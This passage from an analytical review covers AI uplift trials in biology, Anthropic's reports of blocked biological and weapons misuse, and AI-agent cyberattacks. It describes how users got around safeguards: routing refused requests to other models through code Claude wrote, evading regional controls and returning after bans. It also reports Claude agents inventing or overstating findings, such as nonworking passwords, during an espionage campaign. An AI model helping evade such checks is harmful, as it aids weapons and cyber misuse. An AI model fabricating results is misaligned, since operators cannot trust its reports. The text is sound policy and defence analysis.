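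The other outcomes mostly favoured AI. In core task A, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Its success rate was also higher, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended regularly, but one significant result among so many comparisons is weak evidence. The researchers also divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that gets ahead early in a procedure tends to stay ahead at later steps.

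Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. For the core sequence as a whole, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing that completion was low, so it deserves less confidence than a preregistered one.

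The pooled estimate is still the best summary of the trial's results. AI probably helped the novices, but probably not a great deal. At the top of the interval for the core sequence, completion would rise from 6.6% to about 15%, and most novices would still fail. But if a ratio of 1.4 applied to everyone who tries, there would be 40% more successes, which isn't trivial.

Experts had expected AI to help much more. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% completion with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused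 outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is a sensible revision given that the trial could not detect a doubling.

### Better answers at a computer

The virologists had some reason to expect more, because models had begun to beat specialists on written tests. On one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 outperformed 94% of experts on questions in the experts' own specialities. Each question comes with several statements, and the marking is strict, so an answer counts only if it picks out every correct one.

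In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how access to such a model affects novices' performance. The researchers, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, used eight sets of tasks, all done on a computer ("in silico"), and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several AI models. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, usually did one coding task each, either with or without the AI models.

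About 5% of answers from novices without AI were correct, compared with just over 17% from novices with it, which is roughly three and a half times as many. The paper says novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. The effect is still large, and it appeared in seven of the eight sets.

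The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 28%, against 22% for the experts and 5% for novices with only the internet. But on a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 33% and the novices with AI scored 25%. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with a model matches an expert with one.

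On most tests, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with access to models. On the molecular biology test, one model scored 49% alone, almost twice the score of novices who could choose among several models. Some novices presumably overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. If so, they didn't use all of the models' ability, and people may get more out of the same models with practice.

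Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly hindered dangerous use goes too far. The figure is based on what participants wrote about their experience rather than on a test of the safeguards, and answering an exam question is very different from asking for help with an attack.

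Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two trials. On the same scale, the lowest ratio consistent with the computer study is about 2.4 and the highest in the pooled laboratory estimate is 2.6, so the intervals barely overlap. Both results can be right because the trials measured different things. Zhang and colleagues gave participants a well-formed question, often in technical language, and marked a single answer. The novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, notice when the reply was wrong, and then carry out the work correctly over several days. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can do the first two far more easily, which would explain why questions written by experts overstate a model's value to beginners.

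Internet search without AI was also more useful in the laboratory than on the written tests. On the tests, novices with only a search engine got about one answer in twenty right. In the laboratory, search led to demonstration videos, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The computer study has a result that fits this explanation, since in the only set where AI brought no improvement, the researchers had given everyone, including the internet group, the key scientific paper. A missing instruction and some refusals by models make that result less reliable.

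### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The low completion rates may also reflect a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND seven weeks before the Active Site results, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that people overestimate how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse, and that safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security. They say that a model can put into words what makes a technical project succeed, and that three models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user.

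Their evidence came from past cases and from conversations with those models. Conversations can show that a model's advice is accurate, but not that a beginner could follow it. The Active Site trial tested this with newer models, and 73 of the 77 beginners who had AI did not complete the core tasks. On its face, this is strong evidence against the claim that models from 2024 were enough.

A later essay from SecureBio makes a narrower and more persuasive case. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They say a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this kind of judgement is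 a real obstacle for novices, but argue that harmful work may not always require it.

They cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering biology, to show how common the basic skills are. Most of those people had teachers, but an attacker working in secret might not. The trial is better evidence because its participants had none. Over half of the internet group succeeded at core task A, which specialists had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this result challenges that assumption. More than 80% of participants in both groups failed at the other two core tasks, so the trial supports the idea of a spectrum quite well.

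It is less clear why they failed. A lack of manual skill would explain why few people finished, but not why AI made no difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the share of novices with a correct plan from 20% to 60%, and that only one in ten of either group has the manual skill to carry it out. Completion would then be 2% without AI and 6% with it, a threefold difference that a small trial might miss. If the trial did not miss a real difference, either the models' advice on these tasks was worse than their test scores suggested, or the internet group could find equally good advice elsewhere.

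*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) provides direct evidence of bad advice. It presents a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The reanalysis looked at core task B, which begins with a choice of materials that requires no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the difficulty appeared to lie in the hands-on work.

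The notebooks, however, show that many participants had requested both correct and incorrect materials and then used the incorrect ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were working with an incorrect combination and another four had chosen the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

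The 41% probably overstates how well the average novice would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis still changes how the trial should be interpreted. If many participants failed because a model misled them, a better model could remove that obstacle without teaching any manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which seems a reasonable inference, though nobody has yet shown that those 31 people would have finished if they had received correct advice.

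Automation might also reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner points out that the work doesn't establish that a novice could do anything dangerous with such a system, or measure how much it would help one. For now, anyone who wants to avoid laboratory work this way needs access to an expensive laboratory that other people run.

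### Designing a trial that can find an effect

An earlier laboratory study had the opposite problem from Active Site's. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. They attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without it had finished.

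If AI had no effect, chance would produce a first-attempt gap that large about one time in four. The researchers call the study a pilot and do not claim a significant result. They also helped participants who got stuck, so the totals are weak evidence of what people can do alone. The study's practical observations are more useful. An early set-up used a model with vision and speech, which repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based model that replaced it was more accurate, but so wordy that reading its answers slowed people down.

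Romero-Severson and colleagues propose five requirements for such trials. The task must be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong, and it should resemble what a specified kind of attacker would need to do. It should have separate segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next and the researchers can see where people fail. Success should depend on a measurement rather than an observer's opinion. Few people in the control group should be able to finish, because AI can't raise the completion rate much if most people finish without it. At Los Alamos, three of the five people in the control group finished.

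That last requirement needs a limit. Active Site's tasks were so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished, which also hides a moderate effect. The most informative outcomes in its trial were those where about half the participants succeeded. The Los Alamos researchers also argue that uplift trials should give up on statistical significance and concentrate on describing how AI helps. Such descriptions are valuable, as the reanalysis of the notebooks showed, but a government deciding whether to require safeguards needs to know roughly how large the effect is, and a trial of ten people is too small to estimate that.

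Larger trials are slow. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published an account by a co-author of the Active Site trial. The trial took a team of four more than a year, during which developers released four new leading models. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it. The account therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick written tests that companies run on each model are good predictors of how much it helps people in practice.

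Money is a smaller obstacle to such trials than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. Adding a model to a trial that already has its participants costs little. METR considers the shortage of people able to organise such studies the main constraint. It also concedes that testing after release makes sense only when the release can be meaningfully reversed, which rules out open-weight models.

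### Newer models and more skilled people

The models in these studies are old. Active Site's participants used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation. The results are a baseline for mid-2025, and the corrected mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found are a good reason not to treat that baseline as an estimate for late 2026.

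Companies continue to test their new models, but mostly without human participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. The tasks are closer to the confusion of real laboratory work than exam questions are, but no novices take part. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory procedure OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. The procedure was simulated, and the organisms were harmless stand-ins.

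Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning exercise, without laboratory work, that tested whether the company's 2026 open-weight model, Beam, helped novices. Access to the model brought no material uplift. Laboratory trials were only starting. A small study that finds no effect is weak evidence, for the reasons the Active Site trial shows, and Beam is not among the strongest models available.

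For a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, rising to 11% by 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis, and they may also have overcorrected, since they had just learned that their first guesses were far too high.

Even a perfect repeat of the Active Site trial would leave out the people who may matter most, because the trial excluded everyone with more than a little prior experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that users with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped in the trial, but all the participants had little or none, so the data neither support nor refute this suggestion.

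A modest benefit to an expert can add more risk than a large one to a novice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI raises a skilled person's chance of completing a dangerous project from 20% to 30%, and a novice's from 0.01% to 0.05%. The novice's chance rises fivefold, but that is only 0.04 percentage points compared with the expert's ten, so it would take 250 such novices to add as much risk as that one expert. Anthropic has reported real cases of skilled researchers using its Claude models for worrying biological work.

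AI companies have run some planning exercises on paper with trained biologists, but almost all published trials in physical laboratories have tested beginners. METR says this is because experts are harder to recruit than students, original research can't be marked against a known answer as a standard procedure can, and work closer to real danger requires stricter oversight. It urges researchers to start piloting laboratory studies of experts now.

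It also advises companies not to wait for the results before they build safeguards. Classifiers for biological and chemical requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and a company that started only after a trial had found a large effect would be unprotected while it built them. Some decisions have already relied on much smaller studies. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's internal novice trials found notable uplift in planning and contributed to its choice of a stricter safety level for Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies sometimes involved as few as eight to ten people.

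## Biological and weapons research that Anthropic blocked

The laboratory trials tested beginners. Public information about trained scientists comes largely from an AI company's investigations of its own users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five cases in biology and six involving conventional weapons, alongside cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic knows of no other private company that has published evidence of people possibly misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

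### The five biological cases

The users were working scientists, and in four of the five cases their work was linked to a state. They had bypassed controls meant to keep out people in countries Anthropic does not serve. The filter in the table is a classifier, a separate model that checks for forbidden biological content.

| Subject | Who wanted the help | What Claude did | Effect of the filter |
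|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Civilian researchers planning work at a military institute | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Bird flu | A researcher in a credible institution | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Poxviruses | A scientist at a state-associated laboratory | Drafted a complete grant application | None |
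| Venom toxins | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Very little |
| Bacterial and viral proteins | A researcher in a national programme | Helped with computer redesign and progress reports | Very little |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and pain that can last for months. Although the filter had stopped every exchange, Anthropic's analysts investigated further because of the military institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. Its developer had set it up to use another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

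This is a real instance of displacement, which people arguing for safeguards usually have to assume. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic did not say which model received the requests or whether it answered them. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how much the block hindered the research.

Anthropic says less about how it found the other cases. Logins tied the poxvirus account to a group of accounts that the company had already banned. In the toxin cases, the researchers partly gave themselves away, because what they told Claude showed that their work was part of state programmes.

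Anthropic's clearest estimate of how much the models helped is for the bird flu case. The virus has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently between humans, so research on how it adapts to mammals is especially sensitive. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two older, weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic judges that the models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited. The project was at a very early stage, although the group probably had physical samples of the virus. The estimate is plausible for models of that strength, but the researcher presumably found the answers useful, given the number of messages.

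In the poxvirus case, the scientist used Opus 5, a much more capable model. It drafted the whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Anthropic does not estimate the uplift. A specialist could probably have written the application unaided, so Claude may have saved time without giving the laboratory any new ability. The laboratory would still have had to win the grant and do the experiments.

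Across its dual-use cases, Anthropic describes help ranging from organising documents to "true research assistance and acceleration". The cases show that trained researchers want this help badly enough to break the rules for it. There was no comparable group of scientists working without Claude, so the cases don't show uplift, meaning how much further Claude took the researchers.

### Reading intent

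Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries partly because identifying them could put them in danger. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times of the chikungunya case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). He added that gain-of-function research at a military institution was still concerning.

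The difficulty is that the same research can be used to help or to harm. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The poxvirus proposal was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge would help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system. The venom project explicitly aimed to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but its catalogue also covered compounds that paralyse.

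Anthropic argues that users who openly state malicious intent are usually unsophisticated, since a capable user would present the work as medicine or basic science. Scientists in a weapons programme may not even know its purpose. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This history is a good reason not to rely on a user's account of their work. But if people working for a weapons programme would also give an innocent explanation, almost nothing a scientist writes to a chatbot can clear them, and suspicion has to rest on evidence from outside the conversation.

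Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that such evidence would include the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of the money, and signs that the country has an active weapons programme. He did not think anyone could infer a link to such a programme from the published cases. The pathogens are current public health threats in parts of the world, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. A second expert, whom Gounder does not name, said the cases could involve legitimate researchers who wanted the same help that their American and European colleagues get.

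Koblentz accepts that secretive access can be a sign of a weapons programme. It is a weak sign here, because every scientist who uses Claude where it is unavailable has broken the regional rules, whatever the research is for. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 scientists in such countries use Claude and ten of them work for a weapons programme. All 1,000 have evaded the rules, so evasion alone doesn't distinguish the ten from the rest. If eight of the ten have a link to a military institute, and so do 99 of the other 990, a company that bans everyone with such a link stops eight weapons scientists and cuts off 99 others.

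That may still be a sensible policy. It would stop 80% of the harmful use and 10% of the legitimate use, so by Anderljung and Hazell's proposed test, it is worthwhile if the total harm is more than an eighth of the total benefit. A company could reasonably adopt the policy because the harm could be a pandemic. But it would be acting on a small probability of a very large harm, and more than nine in ten of the people it banned would have done nothing worse than break its rules on location.

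A more specific sign in the fifth case was that the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. Scientists sometimes hide details from competitors, but that explanation is less plausible here because the reports were part of a state research assignment. Still, the instruction shows only that the researcher wanted secrecy and doesn't establish the reason.

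### Why the filter let toxin research through

The filter largely did not block the two toxin projects, and Anthropic says it intended this. The company built the filter to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known biological weapons with catastrophic potential. These researchers were experts working on new compounds. Toxins are also not contagious, which limits how bad the worst outcome could be.

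A broader filter would have obstructed a great deal of medicine. Botulinum toxin, which several countries pursued as a weapon, now treats migraine and muscle spasms. Other recent Claude models have had wider restrictions, and ordinary users ran into them. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on one of these models, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

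Anthropic concludes that, in highly technical fields, a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm, because it cannot reliably identify the user's intent. Anthropic considers programmes for trusted users "the only safe way" to offer frontier biological capabilities. Filters would still restrict access to the most dangerous content. For the rest, a provider would need evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and some record of how people use the model.

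It is true that reading a request more carefully won't distinguish between two people who send it for opposite reasons, but vetting may not either. The bird flu researcher belonged to a credible institution, and the toxin researchers had public research programmes behind them. A credential check might have approved all three if they had lived in a country that Anthropic serves. A Biopreparat scientist who sincerely believed the work was defensive would have passed an interview about its purpose.

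In practice, vetting might depend heavily on nationality. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who read the report before its release, told Volz that only trusted researchers should have access to AI tools this capable in biology. He wants to deny them to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea because, he says, those countries are still developing prohibited biological weapons. Such a rule is much easier to apply than judging each project, but it would also exclude many scientists who study diseases circulating around them.

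### Bans and returning users

What happened after the bans is a better argument for checking identity. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the chikungunya case in May 2026, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks the developer was working on the platform again under new identities, and the scientists who used it continued to reach Claude.

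The research continued too, and Claude helped edit the written results. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Claude also wrote much of the code that sent sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic was still banning the group's accounts when it published its findings.

A ban that lasts a few days is only a nuisance to a determined user. It does give the provider some information, since Anthropic learned more about the research from the later activity than from the blocked application. Requiring new customers to prove their identity would make it considerably harder for banned users to return, whatever their motives, but only where the requirement applies. The bird flu researcher used only weaker models, which a programme limited to the most advanced capabilities might leave open to everyone. Covering those models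 too would mean checking far more ordinary customers.

### The conventional weapons cases

The purpose was much clearer in most of the six weapons cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. It had three missile programmes under way, including one for a missile with a stated range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic says that its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, because within hours its members were asking Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but they had already built simulation tools that run without Claude. Anthropic did not name the group, but Volz and McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*,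 both take it to be the Iran-backed Houthis.

Of the other five cases, three were in China and two in Russia. One Chinese user produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another built software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A team of Russian freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, without human approval. In the last two cases, which involved no weapons design, a procurement manager in Moscow sought goods with both military and civilian uses, and a Chinese analyst gathered public information about directed-energy weapons. Most of this falls short of catastrophic misuse, and several of the users probably served states or their suppliers. The four groups that did develop weapons software already had the relevant expertise and hardware, so Claude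 mainly replaced labour. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for explosives and weapons development.

### How far the company's account can be trusted

Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so they don't show how common such use is. A separate search of 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions is a little more informative. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, though Gounder notes that the company did not say how many. McPhillips, writing for CNN, described the 35 as efforts with potentially concerning activity and left out the most reassuring finding, that most were civilian science.

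The word "blocked", used in several news headlines, also overstates what Anthropic prevented. It is accurate for the original chikungunya application, but in the other four cases Claude had done a good deal of work before the company stepped in.

Anthropic says that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats made possible by Claude, a caveat that Bettelheim and Owens quoted. Some of the people who read its findings in advance went further. Volz quotes Weber calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber has long experience of state biological weapons programmes, but the published evidence doesn't establish that any of these scientists worked for one. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said that the findings supported fears of bad actors covertly using AI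 to build dangerous pathogens. Her comment also assumes that the research was meant to cause harm, which Anthropic left open.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, was more measured. In its *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel praises Anthropic's openness and advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact. He is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity, and he considers the risks manageable. He also says the debate is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI. The case of the Yemeni rocket group supports that claim for weapons in general, but the claim is premature for biology. The chikungunya platform also returned within days, which makes the disruption less encouraging than he suggests.

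Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people read its account. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), it was planning a stock market listing that autumn, and it published the findings two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. A company planning a listing benefits from looking vigilant, and alarming stories about a product also advertise its power. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, mentions accusations that AI companies stir up panic for this reason, and quotes a social media user who complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's claims.

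The complaint about verification is correct. Anthropic withheld the names and details, so outside scientists cannot look up the publications and funding that Koblentz would want to see. The accusation of self-promotion is weaker, because several of the disclosures are embarrassing. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would be unlikely to volunteer that Claude drafted a poxvirus application in an hour or wrote code for diverting requests it would refuse. Those admissions are probably the most reliable part of the account. Anthropic's judgements about who the users were, and how little Claude helped them, are harder to accept without an independent check.

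Some scientists had objected to Anthropic's approach to biology before these cases appeared. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, complains that the limits on Fable 5 at its release blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also argues that Anthropic's tests of biological risk deserve little trust because outsiders cannot inspect the questions or the models' answers. As a rough check, the biologist examined a different biology test that the company had opened to outsiders. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes were from a mouse.

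The biologist concedes that some of these criticisms may be mistaken, and errors in one test do not show that the others are poor. The post does not bear directly on the threat investigations, which rely on what users did, but the biologist's demand for evidence that others can examine applies equally to those investigations. The later cut in Fable 5's biology blocks suggests that the complaint about harmless questions had merit.

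Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. In remarks that Gounder quotes, he said the bad news was that these efforts were voluntary. Another company could find similar cases and not disclose them. He told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

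Outsiders do review Anthropic's work on a small scale. *Review of the CB risk determination* examines the company's assessment of chemical and biological risk for another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The reviewers agreed that the model probably fell below the higher of Anthropic's risk thresholds, but thought that more powerful models would need deeper testing. They urged the company to commission independent risk assessments. An outside assessor could check threat investigations in a similar way, by examining the accounts in confidence and publishing a view on the company's conclusions without identifying the scientists.

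## Cyberattacks carried out with AI agents

In the biological cases, Claude gave advice and wrote documents, and people did any laboratory work that followed. In a cyberattack, the model can do much of the work itself. An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a long task by using other software and choosing its own next steps. By 2025, hackers were using such agents to attack real organisations.

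### The campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

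Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on the task. At that ratio, one person could supervise more than twenty such tasks at once.

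The estimate is based on the pace, number and pattern of the requests to Claude. It describes how much of the work the AI did, not how much the group depended on it. Anthropic's public summary first put the peak at thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, which is still too fast for a person at a keyboard.

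Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security researchers were unimpressed. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who complained that outsiders could verify very little. Anthropic had not named the tools or published the technical traces that other organisations would need to check whether the same group had attacked them. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published such traces in a report on a different group that it believed was using language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people "so that open source models are regulated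 out of existence". Meta released open-weight models, so LeCun had an interest as well. Even if Anthropic's motive was questionable, that would not make its account false.

The academics in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly accepted that the attack had happened but doubted how independent the AI had been. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen thought people had directed the operation and that existing automation could have achieved similar efficiencies. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but worried that the AI had largely coordinated them.

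According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, critics also argued that the low success rate, a few break-ins among dozens of attempts, undercut the claim that the campaign revealed dangerous new abilities. But a low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort. Suppose, hypothetically, that a team used to attack ten organisations a year and get into four. If agents let it attack 100 and get into 15, its success rate falls from 40% to 15%, but it has nearly four times as many victims.

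### Spies and extortionists in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 findings, which also covered the biological and weapons cases, partly address the complaint about evidence. This time Anthropic published internet addresses and other traces that defenders can look for, and Microsoft had already described some of the same activity in July.

Anthropic links one spying operation to Russia. The targets and methods fit those of a Russian state group, and Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers took email records from at least eight organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers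 of drone components. They also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.

The same group broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and took more than 300,000 national identity records. In all, it used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also automatically rebuilt its hacking programs when security software began to detect them. Such detection used to slow hackers down. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it adds that capable attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".

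Anthropic suspects that the people involved in the extortion cases are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They gained access to airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into an online software company and used its systems to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

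These attacks were fast. One went from first access to bulk theft in hours. In another, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of sign-in credentials from over 40 corporate networks in roughly 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Banning accounts did not necessarily cut such criminals off from Claude, because they also stole access from Anthropic's customers. They used one victim's access for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the paying customer's identity would not have caught this, since the customer was genuine. A provider can still notice when the activity on an account suddenly starts to resemble a hacker's.

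### How much skill an attacker still needs

Anthropic's broad conclusion from these cases is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Its best example is a single French-speaking activist who, in the spring of 2026, targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and, in one theft, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also built a search service, loaded with tens of millions of rows of personal data, where anyone could look up people associated with the targeted movement.

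A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The group already had relevant training and experience: two members were undergraduates studying computing and communications, and one operator had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The Russian operation had its own custom tools, and the ShinyHunters affiliates were suspected members of an established criminal collective. Anthropic does not assess what the activist could have done without AI.

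The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a few people can now do the work of a team. AI clearly saved these attackers labour, but it is much less clear that it gave them skill. As with the biological cases, there was no comparison group, and Anthropic's selection of cases leaves out attackers who used Claude and failed.

Anthropic also reports that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that most began with familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. So far, autonomy seems to have increased the number and speed of attacks more than the harm each one does.

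That could change with better models. The cyber cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families of Claude. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability that it has withheld from general release.

### The Binance theft

The largest theft of 2026 is weaker evidence about AI than its size suggests. On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that North Korea denied the accusation.

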